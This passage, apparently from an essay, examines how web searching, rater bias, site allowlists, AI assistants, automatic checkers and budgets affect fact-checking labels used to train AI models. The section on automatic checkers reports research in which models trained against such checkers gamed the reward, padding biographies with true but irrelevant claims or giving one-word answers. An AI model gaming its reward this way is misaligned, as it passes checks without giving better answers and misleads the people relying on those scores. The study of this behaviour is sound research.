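Differences in the quality of search results could matter more. Resnick and colleagues did not record which search results their workers saw, but they had excluded people who failed a quiz on the instructions or a short test of political knowledge, so the remaining workers may have searched more skillfully. These workers also had more practice. The median worker rated 14 articles, while Aslett and colleagues' participants saw three.

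Aslett and colleagues also used a different measure from Resnick and colleagues. They counted how many people believed each false article, while Resnick and colleagues measured whether workers ranked the articles in roughly the same order as a journalist. If searching made everyone rate every article one point more trustworthy, belief in false stories would rise but the correlation with journalists' ratings would not change. Searching could therefore make people more trusting in general and still help them tell good articles from bad ones.

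Aslett and colleagues' figures partly fit this explanation. Searching raised belief in true articles more than in false ones in the two experiments that compared separate groups, but it raised belief in false articles more in the three experiments where people judged the same article twice.

A web search doesn't change a rater's choice if it makes both answers seem more credible by the same amount. It does harm when it adds more credibility to the false answer, which could happen if the rater looks up only that answer's claim and finds pages that repeat it.

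Pooling partly explains why large panels did so well in Resnick and colleagues' experiment, because people who search separately make different mistakes. But even a single worker agreed more with a journalist after searching. Pooling would not help an AI developer if most raters found the same misleading page, because errors that raters share, like beliefs they share, don't average out.

### When searching makes the labels worse

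The formula in the first section, *m*(1 − *cd*), assumes that a check either finds the truth or changes nothing. To allow for misleading searches, let *e* be the probability that a check persuades a rater of the myth. Raters who knew better now choose the myth if a check misleads them, so its share of comparisons becomes

*m*(1 − *cd*) + (1 − *m*)*ce*.

More searching makes the labels worse when (1 − *m*)*e* is greater than *md*, or equivalently when *e*/*d* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). Misleading searches can only hurt raters who were right, so they do the most damage when most raters were already right. If 60% of raters believe a myth, searching makes the labels worse only if the rate of misleading checks, *e*, is more than 1.5 times the rate of successful ones, *d*. If 10% believe it, *e* only has to reach one-ninth of *d* to cancel the benefit.

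The table compares reliable and poor search results, assuming every rater checks. The rates for reliable results, *d* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.05, are invented. The rates for poor results, *d* = 0.058 and *e* = 0.176, come from the people who changed their minds in Aslett and colleagues' second experiment.

| Raters who believe the myth, and its share if nobody searches | Myth's share with reliable results | Myth's share with poor results |
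|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 25.3% |
| 30% | 9.5% | 40.6% |
| 45% | 11.8% | 52.1% |
| 60% | 14.0% | 63.6% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 86.5% |

When search results are poor, searching increases the share of raters who favor the myth, unless more than about 75% already believed it. In the 45% row, searching raises that share from a minority to a majority, so the reward model would learn to score the false answer higher.

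The rates in the last column are probably too pessimistic for most questions people ask an AI model. Aslett and colleagues chose popular news stories, many from sites known for poor reporting. A search about the myth that people use only 10% of their brains should usually succeed, because many pages correct it. Poor results are more likely for breaking news, rumors and obscure products. The calculation also leaves out people who first said they could not tell, and it treats judgments of single articles as if they were comparisons.

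In the earlier tongue-map example, 60 of 100 raters believed the myth and only the other 40 searched. Misleading pages would persuade some of those 40, raising the myth's votes from 60 to about 62 if the search results were reliable and about 67 if they were poor. Telling raters to look up only the claims they doubt can therefore be worse than not having them search at all.

### Trusting the speaker and trusting oneself

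Raters also bring their own biases to whatever they find. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022), Draws, La Barbera and colleagues had US workers on Mechanical Turk judge 180 political statements that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The statements came from PolitiFact in the United States and the public broadcaster ABC in Australia. The study reused the task from an earlier one which, according to Resnick and colleagues, asked workers to search for evidence.

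Workers tended to rate statements as truer than the experts did. On a scale where false is −1, in between is 0 and true is +1, their ratings averaged 0.33 too high. They overrated statements more when they liked the politician who made them (a correlation of 0.25). Workers who were more confident in their judgments also made larger errors. The researchers found no significant evidence that workers favored statements from their own party.

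The finding about confidence is another reason not to let raters decide when to check. A tendency to overrate everything is less serious when a rater compares two answers because, like a general rise in trust, it affects both. But liking the speaker would matter if one answer quoted a politician the rater admired.

Draws and colleagues had no group that worked without searching, so their results can't show whether searching reduced these biases. The workers also had little time. The researchers set the payment of $2 for 11 statements from the minimum time the task required and the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which implies about 90 seconds per statement, before subtracting the time spent on questionnaires.

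### Lists of permitted websites

A company can keep raters away from the worst search results by telling them which sites to use. In July 2025 Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet that Surge AI, which had supplied most of WebGPT's contractors, had made for people working on Anthropic's models. According to infoDOCKET's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* (2025), which reprinted part of the report, the spreadsheet listed more than 120 permitted websites, including Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It also listed forbidden sites, including The New York Times and Reddit.

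Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reported that the spreadsheet was in a Google Drive folder that anyone could open until Business Insider pointed this out. Anthropic said that its contractor had created the document without Anthropic's involvement or knowledge. Surge declined to comment on that point. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* quotes project documents that describe the work as making Anthropic's AI sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately.

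The published extracts don't explain why Surge banned particular sites. Reliability is unlikely to be the only reason, since the New York Times employs far more reporters and editors than most sites. Copyright may have been another reason, but many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content. The extracts also don't show whether workers had to check every claim or only use the sites for writing answers.

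A list like this should make misleading searches rarer, lowering *e* in the formula. It would probably have kept raters away from the pages about an "engineered famine". It can also lower *d* when it forbids or leaves out the site with the best source. A rater who finds nothing falls back on belief, which is better than being misled. One of GlobalLogic's raters, by contrast, alleged that Reddit comments counted as valid sources.

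### Checking with an AI assistant

An AI model can do the searching for the rater. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. Their assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Raters recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, judged the same sentences and could search for themselves.

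Working alone, the AI matched the labels of carefully chosen human raters 87.7% of the time. Unassisted raters averaged 75.1%, or 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it scored 60.5%, while a majority vote of raters scored 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the assistant's work. On the 280 hard sentences, only the version that showed search results and quoted evidence, without any reasoning or verdict, gave a statistically significant improvement. It raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. The next table compares results when the AI's verdict, hidden or visible, was right and when it was wrong.

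| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing the verdict raised both *d* and *e*, because raters followed the AI whether or not it was right. Showing only the evidence raised *d* but did not measurably raise *e*. In another trial with more raters per sentence, a majority vote of raters given this kind of help brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

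Two other versions did little to help raters. One showed search results without selected quotations, and it may have failed because raters ignored the results. The other showed two AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", similar to the debate that Nakano and colleagues had proposed to counter cherry-picked sources. Studies of AI explanations have also produced conflicting results, as *Show me the evidence* (2026) points out.

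Working conditions probably affect how much raters rely on an AI assistant. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied too much on AI because checking its advice took more effort than it seemed to be worth. Paying raters per item would make checking seem even less worthwhile, since they can accept a verdict in seconds. Researchers in this area also suggest having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

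The assistant stopped helping as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool, unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence no longer helped on the hard sentences, and raters did significantly worse with the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, than alone.

Besides practice, extra time may have helped the raters improve. They spent about 2.4 minutes on each sentence in the first round and an average of 4.6 minutes across the later round's experiments. Jain and colleagues did not vary the time experimentally, so they can't separate its effect from that of skill.

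## What it costs to check a claim properly

Jain and colleagues' raters took an average of 4.6 minutes to check one sentence in their later round of work. A chatbot's answer usually contains many sentences, and a single sentence can make several claims.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report the cost of checking every claim in 170 answers from eleven AI models. The answers responded to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A language model split the answers into claims, and three professional annotators judged each claim from scratch, recording the web page and passage they relied on. The finished set of 1,913 claims cost about $7.50 per claim.

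That price covers three independent judgments at about $2.50 each. Each judgment took about three minutes, in which the annotator read the question, the answer and up to ten web pages, stopping when one page settled the matter. The rate works out at about $50 an hour, but the money went to an annotation company, so the annotators probably earned less.

The $7.50 excludes the cost of finding the pages, because a program had already searched for each claim and kept only results from 1,397 approved domains, such as government sites and newspapers. The researchers left out PDF files because reading documents dozens of pages long would have cost too much. A rater who had to search for the pages would probably need more than three minutes.

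Two more annotators later relabeled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. The new annotators received the passage behind the original judgment, so the 94% measures agreement on how to read that passage. A fresh search might have found a different one. Even with this much care, the annotators could not settle 29% of the claims from the pages they had. About one in five of the rest were false.

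### $150 or 70 cents

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims. Checking them all at $7.50 each costs $150. Google's contract raters had as little as three minutes for some answers, which costs $0.70 at $14 an hour. The full check costs about 214 times as much, for three reasons:

- It takes a person 60 minutes instead of three, which multiplies the cost by 20.
- Three people do it instead of one.
- Each hour costs about $50 instead of $14, or 3.6 times as much.

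A company could drop the second and third factors by hiring one checker at Google's wage. The hour would then cost $14, still 20 times as much as a three-minute rating.

Answers in the Japanese study averaged 11.3 claims each, so a rater comparing two would have about 23 claims to check. At $7.50 a claim, that costs about $170, whereas Lambert put the price of an ordinary human preference at $1 to $10 or more. A company could save money by checking only the claims on which the two answers differ, since a claim that appears in both gives a rater no reason to prefer either.

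Comparing answers can be slow even when raters don't look anything up. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators who read a question, a source document and two long answers. Annotators took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose the better answer, not far below the ten-minute average for WebGPT's raters. When they also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, the whole task took 455 seconds. These figures exclude unusual times to reduce the effect of breaks.

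Highlighting takes an extra 36 seconds, which costs 14 cents at $14 an hour, so it is a cheap way for a company to learn why a rater chose an answer. But a rater can only mark a sentence as false after recognizing that it is false, and looking up 20 claims would add about an hour to the seven minutes.

### What experts miss

Paying for expertise doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested PhD students on "deep research reports", long documents in which an AI system combines many sources. Each student wrote research questions in a field where they had published a peer-reviewed paper. Pay averaged about $30 an hour, and the students knew full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

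A quarter of the claims the experts checked were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of these right, although they reported high confidence. The test was hard because four in five of the hidden claims were false, and most of those were real sentences into which the researchers had inserted an error. Someone inclined to trust a plausible sentence would do badly. The same people would probably have scored higher on ordinary claims from the reports, about 27% of which were unsupported, but the purpose of the check is to catch false claims.

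In a pilot, Huang and colleagues saw annotators concentrate well on the first several claims and do worse as the session went on. One report could contain hundreds of claims, and a single hard claim could take hours to check. Annotators were slower and made more errors when the material was even slightly outside their specialty.

Adding a second annotator often didn't help. When the second annotator's field differed slightly from the report's subject, they tended to defer to the first, so agreement rose without the labels becoming more accurate. Huang and colleagues give no figures for these observations. If the same thing happens elsewhere, a company that judges its fact-checkers by their agreement rate could mistake deference for accuracy. The Japanese study reduced this risk by having its three annotators work independently.

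The experts did much better at reviewing verdicts than at producing them. In three further rounds, they saw an AI checker's verdict and reasons, and decided whether to change the existing label. Their score on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first review and 90.9% after the third. The first AI checker was right about 73% of the time, so the experts outscored it in that round. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer more than four times in five.

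Jain and colleagues' crowd raters, by contrast, did worse when they saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning. The experts knew the subject and had already committed to a judgment, which may have kept them from being misled. The experts also saw the same claims up to four times. No group rechecked its work without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the claims again.

The project took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. If every hour cost $30, each claim would cost about $13. On the claims in the main test set, the first unaided pass took about two-thirds of the experts' time, and the three reviews took the rest.

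### What automatic checkers can do

Developers have tried to avoid these costs by having a language model do the checking. An early example is SAFE, published by Wei and colleagues in 2024, which splits an answer into facts, runs Google searches and judges each fact from the snippets in the results. Jain and colleagues' checker, which beat the average crowd rater, is also from an earlier generation. It was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and judged answers that Google's chatbot wrote in late 2023 and early 2024.

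On simple claims, even a small model now agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students gave the same verdict on 73% of 200 claims, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano matched each of them on about 77%. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), people agreed on 72% of 958 science claims and the better of two automatic checkers matched them on 69%, though the annotators relied mainly on that checker's search results. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models agreed with one annotator on 80–90% of claims and with another on 90–95%.

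Harder claims need a more expensive checker. SAFE, running on GPT-4.1, got only 55.9% of the claims in Huang and colleagues' benchmark right, because a search snippet rarely settles a claim that depends on a whole paper. Their checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the full report, summarizes the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about each one. With the same model, it got 83.4% of the claims right, at $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims at once cut the price to $0.21, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

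| Who checks | Cost per claim | Cost of 20 claims | Result on its own test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checker in *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written reports | $0.001 | $0.02 | 77% accurate |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | $0.21 | $4.20 | 76.3% accurate |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | $1.16 | $23.20 | 83.4% accurate |
| One annotator in Niwa and colleagues' study | $2.50 | $50 | Not measured |
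| Three annotators in the same study | $7.50 | $150 | 94% agreement on 50 relabeled claims |

The methods were tested on different claims, so these results can't be used to rank them. The 77% in the first row is lower than the 82% a checker would have scored by approving every claim, since 82 of the 100 claims in that test were supported. The checker scored 88.5% on a second set with more false claims, though. DeepFact-Eval may have had an advantage, since the experts had reviewed its verdicts while settling the labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated reviews can tune a benchmark to a checker's tendencies.

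Models also have weaknesses that don't show up in an overall score. All six that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for example, judged 67% of the direct answers correctly and 77% of the details. Four smaller open models were also influenced by the text around a claim. One of them marked 54% of claims as supported when it saw only the claim and the relevant passage, but 93% when it also saw the question and the rest of the answer, even though it was told to judge the claim alone. This resembles the effect of first impressions that Hosking and colleagues suspected in crowdworkers.

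Newer models still differ from careful people on some tasks. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 trace the numbers in AI-written papers to their sources. Its agreement with human labels was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the agreement between two human annotators was at least 0.89.

A model trained against a cheap checker may also learn to pass the checks without giving better answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five methods of training models to be more factual, several of which reward answers that pass automatic checks. On a common benchmark, no method significantly improved on its starting model, except in two cases involving long answers. One method rewarded any claim with supporting evidence, relevant or not, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained true but irrelevant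 claims. Another method taught its model to give one-word answers. The experiments used a small model, and some ran for less time than the originals, so larger models or longer runs may do better.

### Checking only some of the claims

A company that can't afford to check everything could check a few claims at random. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how much a partial check proves. Suppose an answer with *n* claims is equally likely to be entirely true or to contain exactly two false claims, and that checks never fail. If a rater checks *b* claims, the probability that all of them pass even though the answer contains the two errors is

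*q* = (*n* − *b*)(*n* − *b* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

If a check finds no errors, the probability that the whole answer is true is 1/(1 + *q*). Reaching 80% takes five checks for an answer with 10 claims, 10 checks for one with 20, and 40 checks for one with 80. If a rater has time to check only one claim in 20 and finds no error, the probability rises from 50% to about 53%. Errors are therefore harder to catch in a longer answer, even if every added claim is true.

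Checking only the most important claims is a better use of the money. Niwa and colleagues' annotators classed 25% of claims as direct answers to the question, 65% as related details and 9% as irrelevant. Checking only the direct answers in a 20-claim response would cut the bill from $150 to $37.50. This would miss most of the errors, because only 70 of the 250 false claims were direct answers. But a wrong answer usually does more harm than a wrong detail. Many automatic scores do not reflect this difference. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) slightly altered AI answers to 6,733 questions so that each omitted or falsified key information, and found that existing scores were not very sensitive to such errors.

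Another approach is to send people only the claims a model is uncertain about, as Jain and colleagues did with their 280 hard sentences. They measured uncertainty by having their checker judge each sentence 50 times and counting how often its verdicts matched. With five or six ratings per sentence, checking all 1,918 sentences by hand took about 420 hours. Checking only the 280 would take about 110 hours at raters' slower pace on hard sentences.

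This method misses errors the checker makes with high confidence. Based on the published accuracy figures, the checker made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on high-confidence sentences that no person would see. Jain and colleagues also chose the cutoff using the same sentences on which they reported the results, so it may work less well on new ones. Paying the human checkers more did not help much. Unassisted raters scored 68.9% on the hard sentences when offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, compared with 67.3% without the bonus.

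A model's verdict can also guide the choice, because its "supported" and "unsupported" verdicts are not equally reliable. In tests by Huang and colleagues, 76% of the claims that SAFE marked as supported really were. But SAFE recognized only 41% of the supported claims, and the published figures imply that its "unsupported" verdicts were right only about half the time. Checkers of this kind often call a claim unsupported because their search failed. Sending only the claims marked unsupported to people would correct these false alarms, which could otherwise teach a model to avoid true statements that are hard to look up. It would still miss the false claims that the checker marked as supported. *Beyond fabrication* similarly recommends using a model to sort claims for human review and leaving the final verdict to people.

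Reviewers can also start with the claims that are easiest to fix. In a small test with planted errors, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Risk Is Not Review Value*) found that when there was time to review a fifth of the answers, this order caught nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the claims that overstated their evidence. Raters who check only what is quick to check would probably miss overstated claims too.

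Because models do worst on direct answers, a company could have a person check those and a model check every claim. For a 20-claim answer, one annotator would spend 15 minutes on five claims, for $12.50, and DeepFact-Eval would check all 20 in groups for $4.20. The total of $16.70 is about a ninth of the full price, but about 24 times the cost of a three-minute rating.
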